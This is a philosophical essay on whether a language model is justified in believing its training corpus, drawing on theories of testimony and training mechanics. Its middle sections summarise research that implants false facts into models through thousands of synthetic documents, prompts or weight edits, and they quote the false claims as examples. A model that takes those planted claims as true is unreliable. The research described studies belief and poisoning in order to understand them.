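# When a language model is justified in believing its training corpus

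## How a model learns from text, and what the dispute over testimony is about

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from its training corpus, the body of text it learns from. People wrote most of that text, with varying degrees of care, and the program cannot observe the things the text describes during training.

People are often in much the same position. Someone who has never been to Peru knows the name of its capital from a teacher or a book. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, where testimony is any spoken or written statement that someone else may come to believe. Since the eighteenth century they have disagreed about what makes such a belief reasonable. Some hold that the hearer must first have evidence that the source is reliable, and others that she may trust it until she has a reason not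 to. The question also applies to a model trained on web pages of mixed quality, though the model learns quite differently from a person.

### Learning by predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. In a simplified example of theirs, the words "So long and thanks for" lead to 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". To write something, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

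A model can learn facts about the world by learning to predict text. A program that reliably completes "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is ..." with "Virginia Woolf" has picked up a fact about literature. It can use the same fact to answer a question, since answers tend to follow questions in the text it learned from. But the method picks up whatever regularities the text has, sound or unsound. The textbook also gives the example "The professor said that ...", where repeated exposure to sentences about male professors may teach a model to expect "he".

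A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the values of these weights, of which small models have about a billion. At each position in a document, the network produces its probabilities, and the training software looks up the probability p that it assigned to the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is −ln p. In the example above, the loss is about 0.8 if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that". *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, describes the loss as how "surprised" the model is by the actual next token.

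In gradient descent, the software averages the loss over a large batch of text. It then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower that average, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. After the update, the model gives text like that in the batch a slightly higher probability. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the correct answer at each position is the next word in the corpus, so nobody has to label anything. "Correct" here means that the document continues that way, and a sentence with a wrong date changes the weights by the same rule as a sentence with the right one.

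In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released the data, code and intermediate states of a complete training run for a small model, so anyone can work out how much a single page contributed. The corpus holds 332 million documents, and about 80% of its text comes from the web. The rest is code, science and mathematics. The software shuffled the documents, joined them end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. The run took roughly four weeks and made 80,957 updates to the model. For most of the run, each update drew on 1,152 windows, or about 4.7 million tokens, the length of some 3,500 average documents. No document was used twice, and because the run stopped after 89% of the corpus, about one document in nine was never used. A single page therefore contributed at most a tiny share of one or two small updates.

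Together, those adjustments lowered the average loss from 6.59 to 2.58 on text that Donaghy and colleagues had set aside for testing. The typical probability the model assigned to the right next token, out of a vocabulary of 128,256, rose from 0.14% to about 7.6%.

Larger projects use a similar mixture. The corpus for *Olmo 3* (2025), another openly documented model, has about 6 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. Developers strip out boilerplate and duplicates, then run classifiers that score each page for quality, often by how closely it resembles Wikipedia or published books. Donaghy and colleagues relied mostly on the filtering that the makers of their source collections had already done. They did not look for duplicates across collections, so near-copies of the same page in different collections stayed in. Filters like these catch spam and bad prose, but a well-written page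 with a wrong date will usually pass.

Pretraining is the long first training on a very large corpus. Fine-tuning is later training of the same weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers need it because a model that has only been pretrained continues text and may not do what a user wants. In an early case that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a user asked such a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Training on instructions paired with good responses corrects this. Further rounds train the model towards answers that people or other models have ranked higher, and towards solutions that software can check, as in mathematics. The rankings don't guarantee truth either. In one example that the textbook adapts from a public dataset, the preferred answer to a question about ketchup contains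 the false claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

### What the weights hold and what the prompt holds

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. The user's question and any pasted documents form the prompt, and the model computes its reply from the prompt and the weights. Models can learn a good deal from a prompt, including how to do a new task from a few examples, but the prompt doesn't change the weights. Jurafsky and Martin write that "whatever was learned has vanished" when the conversation ends.

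So a statement can reach a model through the prompt or through the training corpus. The model has access to the actual words of a statement in the prompt, perhaps with the name of the website and a rival account just below. If the statement was in the training corpus, only its effect on the weights remains. Two pages that contradict each other appear together in a prompt, but in a training run like that of Donaghy and colleagues they would almost certainly fall into different updates, typically days apart.

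The two routes can also conflict. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore a document in the prompt when it disagrees with what they learned in pretraining. She adds that the weights themselves can contain conflicting information, regardless of the prompt.

A statement can have a lasting effect on a model's weights without showing up in its answers. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned one fact after another. When training used repeated statements of each fact, the model lost the ability to answer questions about some of the earlier ones, and mostly answered with the newest fact instead. Yet the sentences stating the lost facts kept about 69% of the gain in log-probability from the original training. *LMEnt*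 (2025) followed facts through pretraining and concluded that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model acquires or loses.

Whether a model is entitled to rely on what it learned in training is a philosophical question, and philosophers usually introduce it with examples about people.

### Two reports of last night's game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the subject with two cases. In the first, a friend tells a fan who missed last night's game that her team won. The fan knows her friend is a highly reliable sports reporter and has no reason to doubt the friend today, so she believes it. In the second, a stranger tells her the same thing. She has no idea whether the stranger usually speaks the truth, but she has no reason for doubt, and again she believes it.

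Hardly anyone objects to the first belief. The second is harder to judge because the fan's belief is not equally well supported in the two cases, even though both reports have the same content and are true or false together. A belief is justified if it is properly supported, whether or not it is true. If the friend, for once, misread the scoreboard, the fan in the first case has a justified belief that is false. If she had skipped both conversations and guessed, she might have had a true belief with no justification.

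The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it and her belief is justified. Critics have argued since the twentieth century that these three conditions together are not enough. But almost everyone accepts that nobody can know something false, so the fan whose friend misread the scoreboard had a justified belief but not knowledge.

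A belief can also lose its justification. Suppose a neighbour mentions that the friend has been reading out last year's results as a joke. That is a defeater, a reason to think that a statement is false or that its source is unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains that a defeater may cancel a belief's justification or only weaken it. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the fan learns that the neighbour was thinking of somebody else, she no longer has a reason for doubt and may go back to believing her friend. An undefeated defeater is one that no further defeater has cancelled.

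Positive reasons are evidence that a source is reliable, where that evidence does not itself rest on testimony. The fan has positive reasons to trust her friend if she has watched many of the games herself and found that the friend's reports matched what she saw. If she trusts the friend only because other people call her reliable, she does not have positive reasons, because what those people say is also testimony.

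Reductionism is the view that belief in testimony is justified only if the hearer has positive reasons. The fuller definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the hearer must have no undefeated defeater, and that the two conditions together are enough. Non-reductionism is the view that a hearer may believe testimony by default, as long as she has no undefeated defeater. On this view, the fan may believe the stranger. For a reductionist, her belief is unjustified unless she has evidence, apart from what people have told her, that a stranger's report of this kind is likely to be right. Reductionists fear that trusting by default licenses gullibility, while non-reductionists fear that requiring evidence would leave people, especially small children, with very little they could justifiably believe.

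The philosopher C. A. J. Coady introduced both names in 1973, but the views are older. David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), held that our confidence in witnesses comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Thomas Reid argued in 1764, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes, that children trust before they have any experience to reason from, and that this trust is innate and later restrained by experience. Hume's view is called "reductionism" because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. Reid considered testimony a source of justification in its own right.

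### A bridge with two opening dates

Suppose four pages in a training corpus give the year a city's old bridge opened. One, from the city's archive, gives 1932. The other three, from travel sites, give 1923. Their writers all copied the date from one earlier page, which is not among the four.

Suppose all four pages pass the filters and the model trains on each one once. The update that includes the archive's page makes "1932" slightly more probable after words like "The bridge opened in", and the updates that include the travel pages do the same for "1923". Months later, a tourist asks the model about the bridge without attaching a document, so the model has to answer from its weights.

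To decide which opening date for the bridge a model trained on these four pages should believe, a reductionist will ask what evidence the model has, beyond further text, that archives or travel sites get such dates right. (Whether "believe" is the right word for a model is disputed.) A non-reductionist will start by trusting each page and ask what counts against it, and here at least one page contradicts each date. The story deliberately omits the correct year. An archivist can mistype a date, and a date that three writers copied may still be right. A model could be justified in believing the wrong year, or believe the right one without justification, so a search of the city's records would settle when the bridge opened but not whether the model's belief was justified.

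## Whether a model believes and whether a corpus testifies

Suppose the tourist asks when the old bridge opened, and the model answers "1923". We would naturally say that the model believed the three travel sites. This assumes that the model has a belief about the bridge, and that the pages told it something in the way a friend tells a fan last night's score. Anyone who denies that the model has a belief will think that the question of justification does not arise, and anyone who denies that the pages told it something will doubt that theories of testimony can answer that question.

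### Three criteria for belief

A person who believes that the bridge opened in 1923 does more than repeat the date. She can work out that the bridge is over a century old, and she will object if someone tells her it opened in 1950. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned expectations like these into tests for language models. They measure what they call belief depth, which is how closely a fact that researchers have put into a model behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They use three criteria:

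- Generality: the model uses the fact in related tasks, including tasks that never mention it.
- Robustness: the fact survives scrutiny and direct challenge.
- Internal representation: the network's internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true statements.

The researchers chose 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility. The most plausible describe events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Those in the second grade are false but conceivable accounts of earlier events, such as Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022. "Subtle" falsehoods sound right until someone checks them, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" falsehoods contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

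For most tests, Slocum and colleagues put one fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B and compared three ways of doing so. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions that asserted the fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they calculated a change to particular weights so that, for example, "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. For document training, a language model wrote 40,000 documents per fact, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all set in a world where the fact is true. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

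About 20 million tokens of text supported each false fact, at about 500 tokens per document. In smaller runs, false facts typically began to take hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The experiment therefore shows that false facts can take hold when thousands of documents agree on them, but we can infer little from it about how a model would treat four pages about a bridge.

### What happened to the implanted facts

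The researchers tested generality by giving the models tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. A model that had learned the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Direct editing mostly failed. Prompting and document training both did well, except that egregiously false facts often failed to carry over into practical tasks.

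Prompting did much worse on robustness. In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. One of the implanted facts was that it had passed, by 52% to 48%. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer with what it actually believed. The document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted and directly edited models answered that voters had defeated it.

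Most facts implanted by document training also survived a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The egregious facts held up less well. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when a user asked it to criticise a text.

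For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's intermediate values to sort statements into true and false. After either document training or prompting, the probe usually classed the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But the prompted models had dropped the implanted claims when challenged, so passing this test can't be enough for belief.

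A stricter version used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers looked for any single direction in the network's activity that would separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. They could detect most of the falsehoods this way, but none of the claims about events after the training data ended and only two of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the method may have detected that difference.

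So document training can produce something that works much like a belief, provided the claim doesn't clash with basic knowledge. A model has internalised a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering later questions, and these tests require more than that. But there is no independent measure of what a model believes to check the tests against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that finding out whether a belief was successfully implanted requires much the same methods as finding out whether any model has a given belief.

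In a follow-up study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) worked mainly with a small model, Qwen3-8B. When they put a false fact in its prompt, the model usually either ignored the fact or used it while naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it used the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. After they fine-tuned it on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with each fact placed in the prompt before its document, it did so with new facts 86% of the time. They then rewarded the model for using the fact without naming the prompt, which raised the score on several tests. But they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust, since the model may only have learned not to mention its source. They use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes the fact.

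Models can also abandon facts that all of them learned in pretraining. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five basic truths, including the shape of the Earth and 2 + 2 = 4. A scripted user pressed them for 20 turns without offering evidence against the truth in question. Every model at some point endorsed the falsehood or withdrew its judgement. Several of the older models agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship and trust.

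Some newer models resisted such appeals but gave way to a philosophical argument. The user first got them to concede that their confidence only reflected their training, and then argued that they could not be sure of the particular fact. This is close to the reductionist's complaint about testimony. A person might lose that argument and still believe that the Earth is round. But Sokol and colleagues did not test people on the script, and they counted a model as giving way if it did so in one run out of five. A model may also go along with one user without changing what it would tell the next. If even 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't survive every kind of pressure, it seems unfair to require that of an implanted fact.

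### The objection that models have no beliefs

Some critics hold that no result of this kind could show that a model believes anything. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, define belief as the mental state of taking something to be true, and hold that only humans and some animals have such states. On their account, a model has statistical associations between words, and it can give consistent answers without taking them to be true. If it writes out a chain of reasoning, they say, this describes how it formed an answer but gives no reason to think the answer is correct. They conclude that ascribing human-like belief, justification or knowledge to a model is a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs. They propose the word "knowledgeS" for what models have instead.

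Whether a model believes anything depends largely on how belief is defined. If only creatures with minds can believe, and models have no minds, then no behaviour could show that a model has beliefs. Many philosophers prefer a looser standard called interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough. Krzanowski and Lipińska doubt that redefining the terms to fit machines would achieve anything. An interpretationist can reply that it would help people predict what the machines do.

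Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put that reply to the test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt j, they assumed

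logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)). The constant βⱼ sets how sharply the answers switch from no to yes as z rises, and together with αⱼ it fixes the level of belief at which yes becomes the likelier answer. Both constants depend on the prompt, but z has to stay the same across all 16. If a model's answers had nothing to do with one another, no single z could predict them.

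Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse, and some of them required more confidence for a bet than for an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

These results make "belief" a useful word for the stronger models, though Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that the models believe anything. Their test also concerns judgements about cases described in the prompt, not facts learned from a corpus. In two models they examined more closely, about half of the variation in the stated probability for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. Some beliefs may therefore belong to a single conversation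 rather than to the model's weights.

Earlier work had found that good training text doesn't guarantee coherent beliefs. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models on consistent texts in an artificial language for putting objects in order. The models' degrees of belief were still inconsistent, and became more coherent only after further training on texts the models had generated themselves.

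Experts disagree along professional lines. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The questions were about knowledge, which requires belief on the traditional analysis.

| Do language models know things? | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
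|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, in practice | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Possibly, in theory | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The survey is from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but the philosophers' answers to the theoretical question suggest that better models alone would not settle the matter for all of them.

A sceptic about model belief can still discuss justification by reading "believes" as "has internalised". If a model treats 1923 as the correct date whenever the bridge comes up, we can ask whether anything properly supports its doing so, whether or not we call its state a belief.

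### What counts as testimony

Philosophers define testimony in quite different ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the main definitions. C. A. J. Coady's, from 1992, is among the strictest. A speaker must offer a statement as evidence, and it must actually be evidence. The speaker must also have the competence or authority to make the statement, and must direct it to people who need evidence on an unresolved question. Critics object that a person known to be incompetent on a subject can still testify about it, even though her words are not evidence. Peter Graham's definition depends mostly on the speaker's intentions and beliefs. She must offer the statement as evidence, intend the audience to think her competent, and believe that they need the information.

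Jennifer Lackey distinguished two kinds of testimony. In speaker testimony, someone reasonably intends to convey information through the content of an act of communication. In hearer testimony, a hearer reasonably takes the act to convey that information, whatever the speaker intended. A diarist who never meant anyone to read her entries gives no speaker testimony, but a historian may still learn from them.

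A web corpus contains many kinds of text that these definitions classify differently. Suppose a character in a novel crosses the old bridge "the week it opened, in 1925". The novelist doesn't intend to inform anyone about the bridge, so this is not speaker testimony. It's not hearer testimony either if the reader knows that novelists invent such details, though she might reasonably learn from the same chapter that the city lies on a river. During training, the software applies the same rule to the novel as to a history book. If it cuts the corpus into windows, as Donaghy and colleagues' software did, a passage from the middle of the novel may appear without the title page.

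A forum joke is similar. Somebody writes that the bridge opened in 1066 and has been closed for repairs ever since. Regular readers understand the complaint about the roadworks and ignore the date. Only a hearer who misses the tone is misinformed, and Lackey includes the word "reasonably" to exclude such hearers.

A table of the city's bridges, with their opening years and lengths, contains no sentences. But a clerk who compiled it for the public conveyed information by it, so Lackey would count it as testimony on both sides. If the clerk made it only for the office files, it fails Coady's requirement of an audience in need of evidence. Large tables often have many compilers. The encyclopedia discusses a United Nations report on population that combined findings from separate researchers. Before the report came out, no member of the commission believed the combined claim, yet the commission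 seems to have testified to it. If an instrument recorded the table's values, as with automatic readings of river levels, there may be no speaker, and relying on the table is more like reading a thermometer.

A page written by a language model is the hardest case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Grindrod that a model's words can be about things in the world. The idea comes from Ruth Millikan, for whom words have functions that depend on a mapping between the words and states of affairs. If Grindrod is right, a model's sentence about the bridge really is about the bridge, and can be true or false. But it doesn't follow that the model meant to inform anyone, and the review finds no strong evidence that models have real intentions. On Graham's account, then, the page doesn't testify. On the hearer's side it may, if putting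 the page online counts as an act of communication, and a person who publishes it arguably performs one. (Pages from the same model may also share its errors, which is a separate problem.)

The choice of definition matters most to a non-reductionist, who grants a right to believe *testimony* by default. If that right covers only what speakers intend as information, it doesn't cover the novel or the joke, and a model that absorbed their dates along with the archive's would go beyond what the view allows. The choice matters less to a reductionist, who wants evidence of reliability whether the source is a witness or a gauge. The broad definition, which counts as testimony any statement that someone else may come to believe, can cover all four kinds of text, but the model, or whoever trains it, still has to work out which of them anyone should believe.

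### Reasons and reliability

Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that the justification must be available to the believer, for instance as reasons she could cite if asked. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer knows nothing about the process. The classic statement of reliabilism is Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* His reliable processes include perception, memory and good reasoning, and his unreliable ones include wishful thinking and guesswork. Goldman adds that even a reliably produced belief isn't justified if the believer had another reliable process available and using it as well would have led her to give the belief up.

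Internalists reply with cases like Laurence BonJour's 1980 example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one, or that clairvoyance is possible. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. A reliabilist seems committed to calling this belief justified, but BonJour thought it was irrational from Norman's own point of view. A language model trained only on accurate archives, with no information about where its text came from, would be in a position rather like Norman's.

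The internalist standard is difficult for a model to meet because it no longer has access to the pages once training is over. It may name the city archive as its source for the date of the bridge, but that answer is also a prediction of text. One of the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked the trained model to improve a trading program, it cited the 2018 research of a Dr. Elena Marconi and studies by an Oxford institute. The model could give reasons for its belief, but they all came from the invented story behind the training documents. A reductionist would add that these were never positive reasons, since they rested on more testimony.

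Fierro and colleagues propose a test of justification in which an evaluator either traces the belief to training data that clearly states it or checks a chain of reasoning that leads to it. The test doesn't depend on the model's own account, and it can show where a belief came from. But the Fibonacci belief would easily pass the first part, because thousands of training documents stated it. A test of justification also has to consider whether those documents were any good.

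Reliabilism does address that. It also suits machines better, and even Krzanowski and Lipińska remark that it allows for non-human knowers. A model's belief about the bridge would be justified if a reliable process produced it, but we still have to identify that process.

### The generality problem

Suppose that 85% of the dates on the web are right, but 98% of those on archive websites are. A model has learned from an archive's page that a bridge opened in 1932. The reliability of the process that produced this belief depends on how the process is described. "Learning from the web" is 85% reliable, and "learning dates from archives" is 98% reliable. The process was also "learning dates that this archivist wrote while tired", and nobody knows how reliable that is. The narrowest description is "learning this date from this page", which is 100% reliable if the date is right and 0% if it is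 wrong. Under that description, every true belief would count as justified and every false one as unjustified.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process that produces a particular belief belongs to many types, some broad and some narrow, and these types differ in reliability. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no principled way to choose among them. Without one, reliabilism doesn't determine whether any particular belief is justified.

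One reply, which William Alston defended in 1995, is that the relevant type is the general psychological habit the believer actually used to get from input to belief. Someone who believes every date she reads has formed her belief by "believing written dates", even if this particular date came from an archive. She would have a narrower and better habit if she checked where dates came from and believed archives more readily.

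Alston's reply, applied to a model, makes part of the problem an empirical question. The same rule adjusts the weights for every page, which suggests a single broad process. But a network can learn to respond differently to different kinds of text, and if it learns more readily from archives than from travel sites, then "learning dates from archives" describes something it really does. The evidence so far is mixed. Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in their documents made little difference, while consistency among the documents mattered a good deal. If a model draws no such distinctions, the broad type of process is the right one, and the belief it took from the archive is no better justified than the one it took from the travel sites.

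### Whose justification

A developer might check the model's answers about 1,000 bridges against city records and find that 950 are right. She then has good evidence for trusting what it says about the next bridge. But the model itself has no more justification than before, because the check doesn't change its weights. On an internalist view, its belief is no better supported than it was. On a reliabilist view, the check measured the model's reliability without changing it.

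The tourist is in a different position because he hasn't seen the developer's results and may know the model only by reputation, which is itself testimony. If he believes the model's answer, he faces the old question about trusting strangers, and also the question of whether a model's answer is testimony at all. The model might be justified in believing that the bridge opened in 1932 while he has no good reason to believe its answer. Conversely, a model that absorbs every date it meets, whatever the source, may still give right answers about bridges because somebody chose its corpus well. A developer who knows about that choice may be justified in relying on the model, even if an internalist would deny that the model is justified in believing what it says.

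## Trust by default

The tourist has no evidence that the model is reliable. A non-reductionist thinks the tourist may still be justified in believing its answer, provided the answer counts as testimony and he has no reason to doubt it. By the same reasoning, the model may be justified in believing the pages it learned from. The best-known arguments for non-reductionism come from Thomas Reid, who compared testimony with perception; Tyler Burge, who started from the fact that a statement makes sense; and C. A. J. Coady, who started from how people learn a language.

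### Reid's parallel with perception

When people have the visual sensation of a table, they believe a table is there without first testing their eyesight. Reid thought that words work in much the same way. His *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764; modernised English edition from Early Modern Texts) treats both sensations and words as signs that lead the mind to a belief about what they signify. We have to learn many of these signs from experience, as a jeweller learns what a real diamond looks like and a child learns which words stand for which things. Once we have learned a sign, it produces the belief without any argument.

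Reid then asks why we rely on words at all. A listener expects people to go on using words as they did before, and to mean what they say. He argues that experience alone can't establish that they will, because all experience is of the past. A promise wouldn't help either, since people would have to make it in words. He concludes that reliance on others is a natural disposition, citing children as evidence. If trust came from reasoning and experience, children would be the least trusting people and nobody could teach them anything, while the most experienced adults would trust the most.

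In Reid's view, this disposition is matched by a natural "propensity to speak the truth". Even the greatest liars, he says, tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. We also trust our senses and expect fire to burn tomorrow as it did today, and Reid agreed with Hume that this expectation does not come from reason. If instinct is a good enough basis for these beliefs, it seems arbitrary to require reasons for believing testimony. That requirement would also rule out most of what people could believe from others, since Reid thought most people could find reasons for barely a thousandth of what they are told.

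Reid admitted that the parallel is imperfect, because people sometimes lie and nature never does. His argument also depends on our disposition to trust others being matched by their disposition to tell the truth. A child's trust serves her well because the adults around her mostly tell the truth. Whether similar trust would serve a model well depends on who wrote its corpus and what the developers filtered out.

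### Burge's entitlement

In "Content Preservation" (1993), Burge tried to derive the right to trust from the nature of reason. His Acceptance Principle holds that a person is entitled to accept anything that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. An entitlement is a right to believe something, and a person can have this right without understanding it or being able to state it (Herbert 2025, *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*). The principle could therefore cover a small child, or any other believer that can't cite its reasons.

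Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out Burge's argument in three steps:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because making one normally takes a being that has beliefs and intentions and uses reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being has ways of forming beliefs that are normally reliable, and corrects its mistakes.
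3. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it unless something counts against it.

In Burge's own summary, "Intelligible affirmation is the face of reason; reason is a guide to truth."

One difficulty is that rational people lie when it suits them. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar uses reason against this function, and a hearer with no special reason for suspicion may presume that a speaker isn't lying.

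Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that this argument establishes it. A thing can rarely fulfil its function, as with sperm, hardly any of which fertilise an egg. So even if presenting the truth is a function of reason, it doesn't follow that rational speakers usually present it. He adds that much testimony reports what speakers have perceived, and that by 2003 Burge himself had abandoned the claim that perception must be reliable. Graham (2018) reports in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that Burge later also gave up the view that some beliefs based on testimony are justified independently of experience, although he still held that the reliability of testimony has a basis in reason.

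The entitlement is also easy to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who once got bad directions from people with New York accents and now asks a stranger with the same accent. She has a reason for doubt that overrides her entitlement, unless she can draw on experience to show that the accent is irrelevant.

Language models raise a problem for the first step, because a page of fluent English almost certainly came from a person in 1993 and now it may not. Burge does speak of a rational source "or resource of reason", and a model trained on the work of rational writers might qualify as a resource. But then somebody would have to show that such a resource is reliable, and it can produce sentences that make sense without being reliable.

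### Coady's argument from language learning

Hume said that we trust witnesses only because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. In his 1992 book *Testimony*, Coady replies that if this were so, we might have found that reports never match the facts, which he thinks is impossible. He asks us to imagine Martians whose sounds seem to name the things around them. Whenever they seem to report on things out of their sight, we can see those things, and what the Martians seem to say is false. Coady asks what reason we would then have to think they were making reports at all.

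The same thought applies to anyone learning a language. A child learns the word "river" because people tend to use it when rivers are around or under discussion. If people said "There's a river" no more often near rivers than elsewhere, she could not work out what the word meant. So a person who has learned a language must have met mostly true statements about things that people can observe. She cannot later discover that most such statements are false, because otherwise she could not have learned what they meant. Coady built on Donald Davidson, who held that nobody can interpret other people's words without assuming that they are right about most things.

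Critics have looked for cases in which people understand one another and are still mostly wrong. In one by Peter Graham, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imaginary speakers are honest and interpret each other well, but faults in perception or memory make most of their beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings false. *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* points out that Coady's conclusion covers only what is evident and observable. Anthropologists can easily understand a community that tells them false stories about its religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the truths Davidson's argument covers are mostly too dull to mention, such as that bacteria do not study physics. People usually tell each other things they think the hearer doesn't know, and those claims are more likely to be false.

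Reductionists can also use the argument to support their own view. Tomoji Shogenji argues that the observations a child uses to work out what people's words mean are also evidence that people generally speak the truth. If so, the child's trust in what people say rests on her own perception and memory.

### When the language and the claims come from the same text

A model trained only on text learns how the word "river" is used with other words, but it never observes a river when someone says the word. Coady's argument relies on a learner who matches words with things, so it doesn't carry over directly to such a model.

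A model's success at predicting its corpus doesn't show that the corpus is mostly true. Consistent falsehoods are as easy to predict as truths, and a model can learn them, as Llama did with inverse cube gravity. Random falsehoods would be hard to learn from. If every page named a different capital for Peru, no pattern would help a model predict the next one.

The argument works better if we apply it to the people who wrote the corpus. They learned English among rivers, cows and bridges, and their words could not mean what they do unless most of what they write about such things were true. If everybody had always used "river" for cows, their sentences about "rivers" would be true statements about cows. A model trained on their text benefits from this even if it has never seen a cow. Coady's argument therefore supports many ordinary claims, such as that bridges cross rivers, that rivers flow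 downhill and that people get wet in the rain.

This argument doesn't help with the old bridge. Suppose every bridge's opening date on the web were wrong by nine years. Children would still learn English, because they learn "bridge" by crossing bridges and numbers by counting things, and a model would find the text just as predictable. So the argument gives no reason to prefer 1932 to 1923, or even to think that either is right. The fact that most statements are true doesn't make 1923 probably right either, because the archive contradicts it and at most one of two conflicting dates can be true.

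### Is a training update a kind of acceptance?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares default trust to the way a computer saves a document on the current drive unless the user chooses another. The hearer likewise believes what she is told unless something stops her. The encyclopedia also cites work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert as evidence that people accept a statement first and evaluate it afterwards.

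Training looks like an extreme case of this. Each update makes the text it trains on slightly more probable, with no separate step to judge whether the text is true. As with a trusting hearer, no argument for the text's reliability comes first, and the effect remains after the exact wording is lost.

The likeness breaks down over what training rewards. Suppose that a model has to complete "The bridge opened in" with nothing to indicate which of the four pages it is on. It gives 1923 a probability of p and 1932 a probability of 1 − p. Three of the pages say 1923, so its average loss is

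−¾ ln p − ¼ ln(1 − p),

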